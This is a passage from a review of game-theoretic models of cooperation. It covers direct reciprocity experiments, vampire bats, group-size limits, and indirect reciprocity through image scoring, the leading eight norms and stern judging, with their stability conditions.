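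The two thresholds predict behaviour fairly well, but only on average. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of people helped in the first round where mutual help could not be an equilibrium, 49 per cent where it could, and 56 per cent where helping was also risk-dominant. High rates appeared only well above the risk-dominance threshold. At w = 0.875, 86 per cent helped when b was four times c, but only about a third did when b was one and a half times c, although helping was risk-dominant in both cases. People seem to worry that their partner won't reciprocate, even when conditions are slightly above the threshold.

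Most players used one of three simple strategies: constant refusal, tit-for-tat, or "grim", which helps until the partner first refuses and then never helps again. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, although it succeeds in simulations. When experimenters made actions or information unreliable, people became more forgiving, or waited for a second or third refusal before retaliating. The share of these more complicated strategies, which start by helping, rose from about 15 per cent to 51 per cent on average across studies.

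People seem to help mainly because they expect something in return. They help less when they know that a round is the last, and how much they give away in a one-off game does not predict whether they help in a repeated game where cooperation can be an equilibrium. These experiments are therefore good evidence that direct reciprocity works between two people who expect to meet again, but they offer little support for the idea that it makes people generous when they don't expect to meet again.

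### Vampire bats

The best-known animal example is the common vampire bat. The review *Reciprocity* describes field studies in which bats tended to give blood to those that gave to them. In later experiments, researchers removed a captive bat from its group, let it go hungry for a day, returned it and recorded which bats fed it. Again, bats tended to feed those that fed them.

That correlation fits reciprocity, but it could have other causes. Two bats that roost together or are related might feed each other often without either keeping track of what the other has done. A bat may also gain from keeping a partner alive for its company, even if it never gets a meal back. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, report that females feed both relatives and non-relatives with whom they have bonds, and that these bonds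 also predict which bats meet while foraging. Showing reciprocity in the strict sense would require evidence that bats stop feeding partners that stop feeding them.

Biologists disagree about other animals for similar reasons. According to *Game theory in biology*, the question remains open, but researchers increasingly favour explanations other than reciprocity. Pied flycatchers, for instance, help neighbours drive off predators, and field experiments suggest that they reciprocate. But birds that join a mob late run less risk and may benefit directly when the predator leaves.

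### Why larger groups are harder

Refusing to help works as retaliation between two people because the harm falls on the person who failed to cooperate. In a group that shares a common good, someone who stops contributing in retaliation hurts the other contributors along with the offender. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason punishment matters in groups but not in pairs. Boyd and Richerson worked out the consequences in 1988.

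A simplified version of their argument uses groups of n people, in which each contribution costs c and gives the other members b in total. Strict reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everybody else does. If they make up a share x of the population and groups form at random, all of a reciprocator's n − 1 partners are reciprocators too with probability xⁿ⁻¹. Only then does cooperation last beyond the first round. Reciprocators therefore do better than refusers only if

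xⁿ⁻¹ > c(1 − w)/[(b − c)w].

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the right-hand side is one eighteenth, so in pairs reciprocators need to make up about 6 per cent of the population. In groups of six they need to make up 56 per cent, and in groups of twenty 86 per cent. Mistakes make cooperation in larger groups harder still. If 1 per cent of intended contributions fail, a pair gets through a round without a failure 98 per cent of the time, but a group of twenty does so only 82 per cent of the time.

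Under a more tolerant rule, such as contributing as long as no more than one person refuses, cooperation would survive a mistake. But one person in each group could then refuse indefinitely and still benefit from the others' contributions.

Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replied with a model in which people adjust how much they give to the average of what others gave, instead of stopping altogether. In a talk on this work, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature because this change significantly altered the results. Gradual adjustment makes the collapse less sudden, but it still reduces what contributors receive. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, are less optimistic, arguing that members respond less to any one person's past behavior as a group grows, so reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation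 in large groups.

People in a large group can still help each other one to one, so they can retaliate against only the person who failed to help them. Some models, such as the one in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016), let people use reputation as well as their own experience. But if partners meet at random, the same two people meet less often as the group grows, so w, the chance that they meet again, falls. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat stops being stable once w drops to one third.

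## Indirect reciprocity: helping those who have helped others

In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient returns the help, so the same two people need not meet again. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, quotes a remark that direct reciprocity takes a face and indirect reciprocity takes a name. If Ann helps Ben and Cara hears about it, Cara may later help Ann, although Ann has never done anything for her. The two women need not have met, but Cara has to know who Ann is and what she did.

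### How the idea developed

Trivers mentioned in 1971 that a third party might repay a good deed. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden turned the idea into a specific rule. In his game, one randomly chosen member of a group needs help in each round, and everyone else can contribute. Members start in good standing and lose it if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone in bad standing. The group then works like a mutual insurance scheme that covers only members who have kept up their contributions.

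Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and in 1987 argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, in which people continually assess one another as possible partners. In one of his examples, Cara sees Ann help Ben and later helps Ann, who then helps Cara, so a good reputation brings Ann a new partner for direct reciprocity. As Sigmund points out, Alexander also counted as indirect reciprocity what a helper gains when the whole group prospers, a meaning that later writers have mostly dropped.

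Economists came to the subject from the theory of repeated games. Michihiro Kandori asked in 1992 what happens when everyone changes partners each round, and found two ways in which a community can enforce cooperation. In the first, anyone who has been cheated starts cheating too, and people stay honest because their own cheating would spread through the community. In the second, everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence. Cheats get a bad label, their next partners must sanction them, and partners who fail to do so get a bad label too. Such labels can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement, but Kandori left open how people would learn each other's labels.

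Kandori's players were rational and looked ahead. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked instead whether natural selection could produce indirect reciprocity among players who follow a simple inherited rule. They left out direct reciprocity by making it very unlikely that the same two players would meet twice.

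### The 1998 simulation

Each of 100 players had an image score, which everyone could see, and a threshold k. A generation went as follows:

1. All players started with a score of 0.
2. The program picked a donor and a recipient at random, 125 times in all, so each player took part 2.5 times on average.
3. The donor helped if the recipient's score was at least k. Helping cost the donor 0.1, gave the recipient 1 and raised the donor's score by one point. Refusing lowered it by one point, whoever the recipient was.
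4. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited k but not the score.

Thresholds (k) ran from −5, which meant helping everyone, to 6, which meant helping no one. The strictest threshold that still let players help newcomers was k = 0, which also meant helping anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. Starting from a random mixture of thresholds, players with k = 0 made up the whole population within 166 generations.

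Cooperation needed only about two interactions per lifetime. With two, an individual that refused to help had only a one-in-four chance of losing help later, because it had to be a donor first and a recipient second. This risk still mattered because the benefit of receiving help was ten times the cost of giving it.

When Nowak and Sigmund let one in 1,000 offspring mutate and raised the number of pairs to 300, the population no longer stabilized. Players with thresholds of 0 or −1 kept cooperation going for long periods. Then players who helped almost everybody became common by chance, refusers spread by exploiting them, and strict discriminators eventually replaced the refusers. Cooperative periods lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

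Cooperation also depended on how many people saw each act. When only about ten onlookers learned of it, players with cooperative thresholds made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 over time, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

### How much a discriminator must know

A smaller model has only two strategies. Refusers never help. Discriminators help unless they know that the recipient has a bad reputation, and they know a recipient's reputation with probability q. If each player in a pair has one turn as donor, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

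| | Against a discriminator | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Refuser | b(1 − q) | 0 |

Discriminators are stable against refusers if b − c > b(1 − q), which gives

q > c/b.

The discriminator is the conditional helper from the first section, using reputation to recognise refusers. Among discriminators, a helper always receives help and a refuser receives it with probability 1 − q, so helping raises the chance of receiving help by q.

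The table is also the tit-for-tat table in another form. Multiplying the totals in that table by 1 − w turns them into averages per round, and the result is the same as here with w in place of q. Discriminators are therefore risk-dominant if

q > 2c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators are stable when they know more than a third of reputations and risk-dominant when they know more than half. Nowak and Sigmund compared the stability condition to Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance replacing relatedness. But under Hamilton's rule, rare helpers can spread among refusers when rb > c, whereas discriminators can spread only after reaching a threshold, which is half the population when they know half of reputations (q = 0.5).

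Discriminators in this model help strangers whose reputation they don't know. Nowak and Sigmund found that these trusting discriminators replace more suspicious ones once discriminators of both kinds make up more than c/b of the population, because helping a stranger in the first round earns a good reputation for later rounds.

People must also interact often enough for reputations to matter, because refusers start with a good name and lose it only when they first refuse someone. In the version where each player is either a donor or a recipient in each round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the average must exceed two rounds if people know every reputation, five if they know half and eleven if they know 40 per cent.

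### Why image scoring undermines itself

The payoff table treats a reputation as knowledge of what type of person someone is. A discriminator who turns away a refuser is still recognisably a discriminator. But an image score records only acts, so a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation too. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are all discriminators, and Ann fails by accident to help someone:

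| Donor | Recipient | What the donor does | Donor's new reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A good player | Means to help but fails | Bad |
| Ben | Ann | Refuses, because Ann is bad | Bad |
| Cara | Ben | Refuses, because Ben is bad | Bad |

One accident has given three well-meaning people a bad reputation. Each can regain a good one by helping the next recipient who has a good reputation, but is less likely to receive help until then.

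Ben would have done better to help Ann. Let x now be the share of discriminators in the population. Helping costs Ben c and keeps his reputation good, which raises his chance of receiving help at his next opportunity by qx. If he is a donor and a recipient equally often, each act of help therefore brings him, on average,

bqx − c.

Under image scoring, the net return from helping is the same whether the recipient has a good or bad reputation. The three strategies therefore differ only in how often they help. Unconditional helpers always help, refusers never do, and discriminators help some of the time. Unconditional helpers do best if the net return is positive, and refusers do best if it is negative. Discriminators come in between, except when everyone has a good reputation. They then help everyone and earn as much as unconditional helpers.

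In 2001, the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that under image scoring, players have good reason to look after their own score but none to consult the recipient's. But if everyone ignored recipients' scores, a good score would bring no reward. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own scores, fewer than one interaction in 1,000 was cooperative.

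Mistakes make the problem worse because they ensure that some people always have bad reputations. The next table gives the average payoff of a single player among discriminators when b = 3, c = 1 and 5 per cent of intended help fails at no cost to the donor:

| Single player | 20% of reputations known | 80% of reputations known |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional helper | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| Discriminator | 1.88 | 1.58 |
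| Refuser | 2.28 | 0.57 |

Refusers can invade when the level of knowledge is 20 per cent. They do badly when it is 80 per cent, but then unconditional helpers invade. No level keeps both out, because the condition that makes refusing unprofitable, bq(1 − e) > c, also lets unconditional helpers beat discriminators. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, likewise concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once people make errors, although a rule like Sugden's, which excuses justified refusal, can.

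Better information also spreads the effects of a mistake further. If discriminators know 80 per cent of reputations, 79 per cent of discriminators are in good standing at any time. If they know every reputation, nobody gives a recipient in bad standing the benefit of the doubt, and the share in good standing shrinks by 5 per cent each round until everyone is in bad standing.

### How refusers get back in

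Without mistakes or refusers, the shares of discriminators and unconditional helpers change only by chance. When people interact many times, refusers cannot invade as long as discriminators make up more than c/(bq) of the population. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8, that is 42 per cent. If the share of discriminators drifts below this level, refusers spread until they have replaced everyone else.

When mistakes occur, selection rather than chance brings the population to the danger point. If 5 per cent of intended help fails in the same example, unconditional helpers gain on discriminators until discriminators make up 44 per cent of the population. At that share, refusers earn as much as everyone else. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes this mixture as cooperative and stable against small disturbances, but expects random shocks to push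 it into universal refusal eventually.

More frequent invasions by refusers can protect cooperation. In a version of the model with exactly two rounds and full information, refusers fail at once if discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, and take over if discriminators make up less than half (again with b = 3 and c = 1). Between these levels, refusers spread for a while and then die out, leaving more discriminators than before. Discriminators gain on unconditional helpers during the invasion because they save c whenever they refuse to help a refuser in the second round, when a bad reputation no longer matters. If invasions are rare, the share of discriminators has time to drift below half, where refusers win. The protection from frequent invasions disappears when players do not know which round is the last.

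### What Nowak and Sigmund replied

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged in 1998 that discriminators lose score by refusing bad recipients, and thought Sugden's rule a good approximation to how people behave. They defended image scoring on the grounds that observers need less information, since they have to see only whether the donor helped. To excuse a justified refusal, observers must also know the recipient's reputation. If they get that wrong, they may condemn a donor who followed the rule, and the error can spread to others.

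They also tried letting donors take their own scores into account. In one version, players helped if the recipient's score was high enough or their own was low, so someone who had lost a good reputation by refusing to help a refuser could quickly regain it. Players cooperated in 70 per cent of interactions with full information and 80 per cent with partial information. But the extra generosity also benefited refusers, who became the most common single type.

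Later models changed what players know about each other. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* cites work in which players learn more reputations over time, which can let discriminators and unconditional helpers coexist stably. A young player's refusals do less damage because fewer people know about them, while an older refuser is easier to identify. Sigmund also describes a more tolerant rule by the mathematician Ulrich Berger, under which an observer samples two of the recipient's past acts and overlooks a single refusal. This rule can sustain cooperation even if the observer doesn't know whom the recipient refused.

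These replies are a reasonable defence of simple scores, which many people seem to use in experiments, but not of the original rule. In the versions where cooperation lasts, people gain knowledge over time or are more tolerant. Sigmund accepts that without such additions, cooperation eventually breaks down.

### Helping because someone helped you

In the cases so far, the donor considers what the recipient has done for others, which researchers call downstream reciprocity. In upstream reciprocity, a person who has received help passes it on to someone else, regardless of what that other person has done. If Ann holds a door open for Ben, Ben may hold the next one for Cara. Some writers, including Sigmund, swap the two labels.

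In 1989, Boyd and Richerson compared upstream and downstream reciprocity using circles in which each person can help the next. Under the upstream rule, Ann keeps helping Ben as long as the person behind her keeps helping her. Under the downstream rule, she keeps helping Ben as long as she sees him help the person after him. The downstream rule worked much better because Ann could respond directly if Ben refused to help, but it required her to watch what he did. Even so, cooperation survived only in circles that were small, closed and long-lasting.

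In a large population with changing partners, upstream reciprocity on its own cannot keep refusers out. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) assumes that a share h of upstream reciprocators feel grateful at any time and help whomever they meet next. If upstream reciprocators make up a share x of the population, both they and refusers receive bhx on average, but helping lowers the reciprocators' average payoff by ch. Refusers are therefore ahead by ch however common reciprocators are and, as with unconditional help, the size of b makes no difference.

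Adding downstream reciprocators can change the outcome. They refuse those who never help but help upstream reciprocators who have a good reputation, so upstream reciprocators receive more help. Depending on the numbers used, all three types may coexist or downstream reciprocators may take over. Dubey and Chakraborty simplify this version by fixing the share of individuals who feel grateful and the share who have a good reputation. But they also simulated finite populations, tracking each individual's experiences and reputation, and again found that downstream reciprocity mostly increased cooperation.

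One person can practise both upstream and downstream reciprocity. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) models players who help everyone in their group after receiving help, and otherwise help only those with a good reputation. If tracking gratitude and reputations doesn't lower players' payoffs, they coexist with players who never help whenever the benefit of help, b, is more than twice its cost, c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they make up half the population when people interact in pairs, 13 per cent in groups of six and 4 per cent in groups of twenty. Unconditional helpers cannot spread and upset this balance, but only because the model gives a bad reputation to them and everyone else who does not follow the combined rule.

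## Which rules for judging people keep cooperation stable

Image scoring fails because discriminators lose their own good standing when they refuse to help someone in bad standing. An assessment rule that also considers the recipient's standing can avoid this. The models below assume public assessment, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of each person, even when that opinion is wrong. Disagreement between observers changes several of the results.

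### What an assessment rule takes into account

A social norm in these models combines an assessment rule, which sets the donor's new reputation after each act, with an action rule, which determines whom to help. Researchers classify norms by how much information they use. A first-order norm uses only whether the donor helped. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own reputation before the act. Each added piece of information doubles the number of situations an assessment rule has to cover, and in each situation the rule can assign the donor a good or bad reputation. This gives 4 possible assessment rules at first order, 16 at second order (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021, *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*) and 256 at third order.

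Four rules come up most often. Each cell gives the donor's new reputation:

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The rules differ only in how they treat a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation. Suppose Ann gets a bad reputation by accidentally failing to help someone, and Ben then refuses to help her. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ben keeps his good reputation, so Ann's mistake harms only her own. Under image scoring he loses it for refusing, and under shunning he loses it whether he refuses or helps her.

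Under image scoring or shunning, a discriminator takes on the reputation of each recipient it meets. If the only mistakes are reversed assessments, half of all discriminators end up with a bad reputation, however rare the mistakes are. Under simple standing or stern judging, the share with a bad reputation is only m, the chance that an assessment is reversed.

### The search for stable norms

In 2004 the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested every norm up to the third order. The donor and the recipient can each be good or bad, which gives four situations and 16 possible action rules. Combined with 256 assessment rules, these make 4,096 norms.

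A norm had to meet two requirements. First, nearly everybody had to help when everybody followed the norm and errors were rare. Second, no rare player with a different action rule could do better than those who followed the norm, even though intended help sometimes failed and observers sometimes reported the wrong reputation. Checking the 15 other action rules was enough, because a single dissenter cannot change how everyone else assigns reputations.

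Eight norms passed whenever b was greater than c, and they became known as the leading eight. They agree on what happens when the recipient is good: a donor who helps becomes or stays good, and a donor who refuses becomes or stays bad. They also agree that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. They differ in the remaining three situations:

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
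|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Unnamed (L4) | Good | Bad | Good |
| Unnamed (L5) | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Everyone helps good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. Bad donors also refuse bad recipients, except under standing and consistent standing, where a bad donor who meets a bad recipient can regain a good reputation only by helping. Of the eight norms, only simple standing and stern judging are second-order, because their assessments do not depend on the donor's previous reputation.

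In 2006 Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined what the eight have in common. Later authors usually summarise it as four principles:

- Good people help each other and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- A good person may refuse a bad one without losing a good name.
- A bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

Image scoring violates the principle that excuses justified refusal, as does shunning.

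### What a good name is worth

An exhaustive search shows which norms keep cooperation stable but not why, and it has to assume particular error rates. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives conditions that cover every third-order norm and any error rate. The method compares the cost of helping with the value of the reputation it earns.

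Suppose two players follow the same norm, but one now has a good reputation and the other a bad one. The player with the good reputation will probably earn more until later acts have replaced both reputations. Let V be the total difference in their expected payoffs from now on. V is finite even if the game never ends, because the effect of the starting reputation wears off.

In each round of the model, a player who is chosen to take part is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient. V then depends on three differences between a good player and a bad one:

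- u, how much likelier the good player is to receive help as a recipient
- k, how much likelier the good player is to give help as a donor
- s, how much likelier the good player is to have a good name after the next turn as donor

Ignoring failed help for now, the value of a good name is

V = (ub − kc)/(1 − s).

The numerator is what the good player gains between one turn as donor and the next. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for reputations that last longer than that interval. If a bad reputation is hard to lose, s is larger and a good reputation is worth more.

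For a second-order norm with discriminators, this reduces to V = b. Discriminators help every good recipient and no bad one, so u = 1. They ignore their own reputation when deciding whom to help, so k = 0, and the assessment rule ignores it too, so s = 0. A reputation therefore lasts only until the player's next turn as donor. Since the two roles are equally likely, a player is a recipient once, on average, before then. A good player therefore receives b on average during that time, and a bad player receives nothing.

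### The condition for stability

A donor deciding whether to help now has a simple comparison to make. Let g be the reputational gain from helping, meaning the chance of a good name after helping minus the chance of one after refusing. It can differ between situations, and it is negative if refusing is better for the donor's name. Glynatsi and colleagues' theorem is that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if

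- gV > c in every situation where the action rule requires help, and
- gV < c in every situation where it requires refusal.

The theorem confirms Leimar and Hammerstein's objection to image scoring. Under image scoring, the gain g is 1 − 2m whether the recipient is good or bad, so gV cannot be above c for good recipients and below c for bad ones. No other first-order norm can make discrimination stable either, because g does not depend on the recipient under any of them.

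Under shunning, g is 1 − 2m for good recipients and zero for bad ones, and V = b. Shunning is therefore stable when (1 − 2m)b > c, even though it leaves half the population in bad standing. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that stable norms can support almost any level of cooperation, because the theorem restricts the differences between assessments but not how favourable assessments are overall.

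### Deriving the leading eight and the secondary sixteen

Only some stable norms produce nearly full cooperation. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, identified these norms for the case where errors are very rare. Under these norms, nearly everyone must be in good standing. If good and bad players were both common, nearly full cooperation would require helping both, and players who refuse to help could take over.

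Three requirements follow:

1. Good donors must help good recipients and keep their good name by doing so.
2. Good donors must refuse bad recipients. Almost every donor is good, so otherwise a bad name would cost nothing.
3. The population must recover from mistakes. Good donors must stay good when they refuse a bad recipient, and bad donors must regain a good name by following the action rule when they meet a good one.

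What remains open is whether a bad donor should help a good recipient.

If the answer is yes, good and bad donors give equally often, so k = 0. Both are good after their next turn, so s = 0 and V = b. If there are no errors and assessments are certain, g can only be 1, 0 or −1. Helping a good recipient is worthwhile only if g = 1, so refusing to help one must always earn a bad reputation, and b must be greater than c. This settles five of the eight assessments. Any choice for the other three is stable, provided bad donors who meet bad recipients do whatever is best for them. Each of these three has two options, which gives 2³ = 8 norms, known as the leading eight.

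If bad donors instead refuse good recipients, they must regain a good name anyway. A good player then pays c at the next turn as donor while a bad player pays nothing, so k = 1 and V = b − c. For a good donor to help, b − c must exceed c, or

b > 2c.

A good donor who refuses a good recipient saves c now, misses out on b once, on average, and saves c again by refusing at their next turn as donor. Four assessments can now be either good or bad, which gives 2⁴ = 16 norms that Murase and Hilbe call the secondary sixteen. The simplest is "forgiver", under which donors become bad only if they are good and refuse a good recipient. They become good again at their next turn as donor, whatever they do.

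With c = 1, all 24 norms are stable when b = 3, but only the leading eight are stable when b = 1.5. No norm of this kind outside these 24 is both stable and nearly fully cooperative, however large b is. Murase and Hilbe checked every norm numerically, with error rates of 0.1 per cent. They suggest that the leading eight seem more natural because people in many cultures expect a costly apology, and that human norms may therefore have evolved where b was not much greater than c. This is speculative, since people could expect apologies for other reasons.

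### How many mistakes a norm can withstand

Under stern judging, three kinds of error weaken the link between helping and a good reputation. Intended help fails with probability e, in which case the donor loses no payoff. An observer sees a refusal as help with probability d, perhaps because the refuser has hidden it. The final assessment is reversed with probability m.

A donor who actually helps a good recipient gets a good name with probability 1 − m. A donor who refuses gets one with probability (1 − d)m + d(1 − m). The difference is (1 − d)(1 − 2m). Since intended help succeeds only with probability 1 − e, trying to help raises the chance of a good name by

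g = (1 − e)(1 − d)(1 − 2m).

Failed help also reduces the value of a good name to (1 − e)b and the expected cost of trying to help to (1 − e)c. These two reductions cancel, so stern judging is stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − d)(1 − e)(1 − 2m)].

If all three error rates are 5 per cent, b must be at least about 1.23 times c for stern judging to be stable. The minimum rises to 1.54 times c at 10 per cent and 2.6 times c at 20 per cent. With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging is stable if all three rates are 22 per cent but not if they are 23 per cent. Reversed assessments do the most damage because they give helpers bad reputations and refusers good ones. If m is one half, reputations contain no information and no benefit, however large, makes stern judging stable.

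This is the earlier condition q > c/b with g in place of q, because discriminators now know every reputation but some are wrong.

Simple standing has exactly the same threshold, because it treats donors who meet good recipients in the same way. That is surprising, since stern judging usually does better in evolutionary simulations. The next table compares the two with other norms when b = 3, c = 1 and all three error rates are 5 per cent. The last two columns show how much more or less a single dissenter earns than the discriminators do, over an average of one turn in each role:

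| Norm | Stable if b/c exceeds | Discriminators in good standing | Unconditional helper | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Never stable | 51% | +0.67 | −0.69 |
| Simple standing | 1.23 | 91% | −0.08 | −1.24 |
| Stern judging | 1.23 | 91% | −0.30 | −1.24 |
| Shunning | 1.23 | 35% | −0.62 | −0.48 |
| Staying | 1.12 | 90% | −0.09 | −1.43 |

Refusers do equally badly under simple standing and stern judging, but unconditional helpers do much worse under stern judging. Under both rules they lose c whenever they help someone with a bad reputation, but under stern judging they also lose their own good reputation. This matters because cooperation often collapses after unconditional helpers have become common by chance. Glynatsi and colleagues averaged over all 15 alternative action rules and likewise found that departing from stern judging lowers a player's payoff more than departing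 from simple standing.

Staying withstands more errors than any other norm in the leading eight. Under this norm, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whether or not they help, so a bad reputation lasts longer and a good one is more valuable. It also means that someone who loses a good reputation by mistake takes longer to regain it.

### Universal refusal is stable too

If nobody ever helps, a good reputation brings no benefit, so V is zero. Then gV is less than c in every situation, and refusing is always the best choice. This holds for any assessment rule, including stern judging. Even a community that agrees perfectly about who is good and who is bad can remain uncooperative if nobody acts on those judgments.

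The leading eight rules can keep cooperation going but not start it. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) calculates how common discriminators must be before they gain on refusers. With a benefit of b = 3, a cost of c = 1, and a 5 per cent chance each that help fails and that an assessment is reversed, the tipping point in the model is about 39 per cent under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, but about 3 per cent under staying.

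The difference comes from what happens when most people are refusers. Under simple standing and stern judging, refusers gain good reputations by refusing each other, and discriminators then help them. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators lose their good reputations when they refuse to help refusers. Under staying, an encounter with a bad recipient changes nobody's reputation, so refusers keep their bad reputations, discriminators keep their good ones, and the few discriminators mostly help each other.

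Sasaki and colleagues describe a rule called staying, under which observers do not judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. It requires less effort than the third-order rule in the leading eight but produces the same reputations. Their model somewhat favours staying because everyone plays so many rounds that reputations settle before payoffs matter. With fewer rounds, discriminators would lose more by helping refusers who had not yet been identified.

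### Does a norm need to be complicated?

A norm could go beyond the third order by also considering past reputations. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested whether this helps. Their fourth-order norms consider the recipient's previous reputation as well as the present one, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assessment rules and 256 action rules.

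The simulation for each assessment rule had a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players began with random action rules, tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched to a random rule. Intended help failed 1 per cent of the time, and there was a 1 per cent chance of assigning or recalling a reputation wrongly. The result was the share of all encounters in which donors helped.

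Only about 0.2 per cent of the fourth-order norms, or about 130, produced help in more than 90 per cent of encounters. To compare them, Santos and colleagues measured a norm's complexity by counting the terms in the shortest logical formula for when a donor becomes good, written as alternatives joined by "or". The formula for image scoring has one term (the donor helped), and the formula for simple standing has two (the donor helped, or the recipient was bad). Stern judging has four (the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad). The most complicated norms have 32.

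Cooperation passed 90 per cent under stern judging, and more complicated norms did not do noticeably better. Simple standing no longer worked well, as it had when players could choose only from third-order action rules. Adding strategies changed which forms of cooperation lasted, as it did in García and Traulsen's simulations of direct reciprocity.

The successful fourth-order norms shared a pattern. It concerns recipients whose present and previous reputations are the same:

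- If the recipient has stayed good, donors become good by helping and bad by refusing.
- If the recipient has stayed bad, good donors keep their good name by refusing and lose it by helping.

Only four of the leading eight norms fit: consistent standing, L5, stern judging and judging. They are the four in which a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Staying does not fit, although it withstands the most errors and has the lowest tipping point. This is probably because the theorem covers only one rare dissenter at a time, whereas in a small population unconditional helpers can build up by chance if they lose almost nothing. The norm that best keeps out people who refuse to help may therefore not last the longest.

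When Santos and colleagues reduced the payoffs of players who used complicated action rules, fourth-order norms no longer supported cooperation, but stern judging still did. This is fairly good evidence that a norm need not consider more than the act and the recipient's reputation. Stern judging can still be hard to apply, because an observer must know the reputation of every recipient. In the simulations, everyone has that information, with few mistakes.

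Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who named the norm in *Stern-Judging*, attributed its success to a similar simplicity. In each situation, one act earns a good reputation and one earns a bad reputation, so punishment is certain but a single correct act is enough to end it.

### Norms that leave something to chance

Real judgements are less consistent than these rules. Murase and Hilbe also studied norms that give a donor a good name with some probability between zero and one. They found that a second-order norm supports nearly full cooperation whenever b > c if

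- helping a good person always earns a good name and refusing one always earns a bad name, and
- refusing a bad person earns a good name at least sometimes, and no less often than helping that person does.

A community does not have to excuse every justified refusal, but each mistake does more damage if it excuses fewer of them. If it excuses a share a of them, each person who gets a bad name by mistake causes 1/a refusals on average before everyone has a good name again. That means one refusal if the community always excuses them and ten if it excuses one in ten. If it never excuses them, the norm becomes shunning and the damage keeps spreading.

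Cooperation needs a larger benefit to remain stable when a norm is lenient towards people who refuse good recipients. Suppose that, under a version of consistent standing, a good donor who refuses a good recipient loses their good name only half the time. If one act of help always restores a good name, the benefit b must be more than twice the cost c. If help restores it only 60 per cent of the time, b need only be more than 1.2 times c, because a bad name lasts longer. But each mistaken bad name then causes about 1.7 refusals instead of one. Murase and Hilbe found that norms that correct mistakes faster generally need a larger benefit to remain stable.

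The same is true of norms that change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. One such norm restores a bad player's good name once somebody has refused to help them. Adding this rule to any of the leading eight norms halves the number of refusals that follow from a mistaken bad name, but it also halves the value of a good name. A bad player is equally likely to be donor or recipient on their next turn, and either role restores their good name, so they miss the benefit b only half the time. Stability then requires b/2 > c, or b > 2c.

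If recipients can be cleared, a norm can be stable even without excusing justified refusal. Under some of the stable norms, a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse, as under shunning, so the donor may as well refuse and save c. But the refusal makes the recipient good, so the bad reputation passes from recipient to donor instead of spreading, and the donor can become good again by helping the next good person.

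First-order norms can come close to stability if they are forgiving enough. Under generous scoring, which Laura Schmid and colleagues proposed in 2021, helpers always get a good reputation and refusers get one with probability 1 − c/b, whoever the recipient was. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good reputation by c/b. Since a good reputation is worth V = b, this gain exactly offsets the c that the helper gives up, and every action rule earns the same. Generous scoring is the counterpart of generous tit-for-tat, and random drift can undermine it in the same way.

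## Punishment: making it costly not to help

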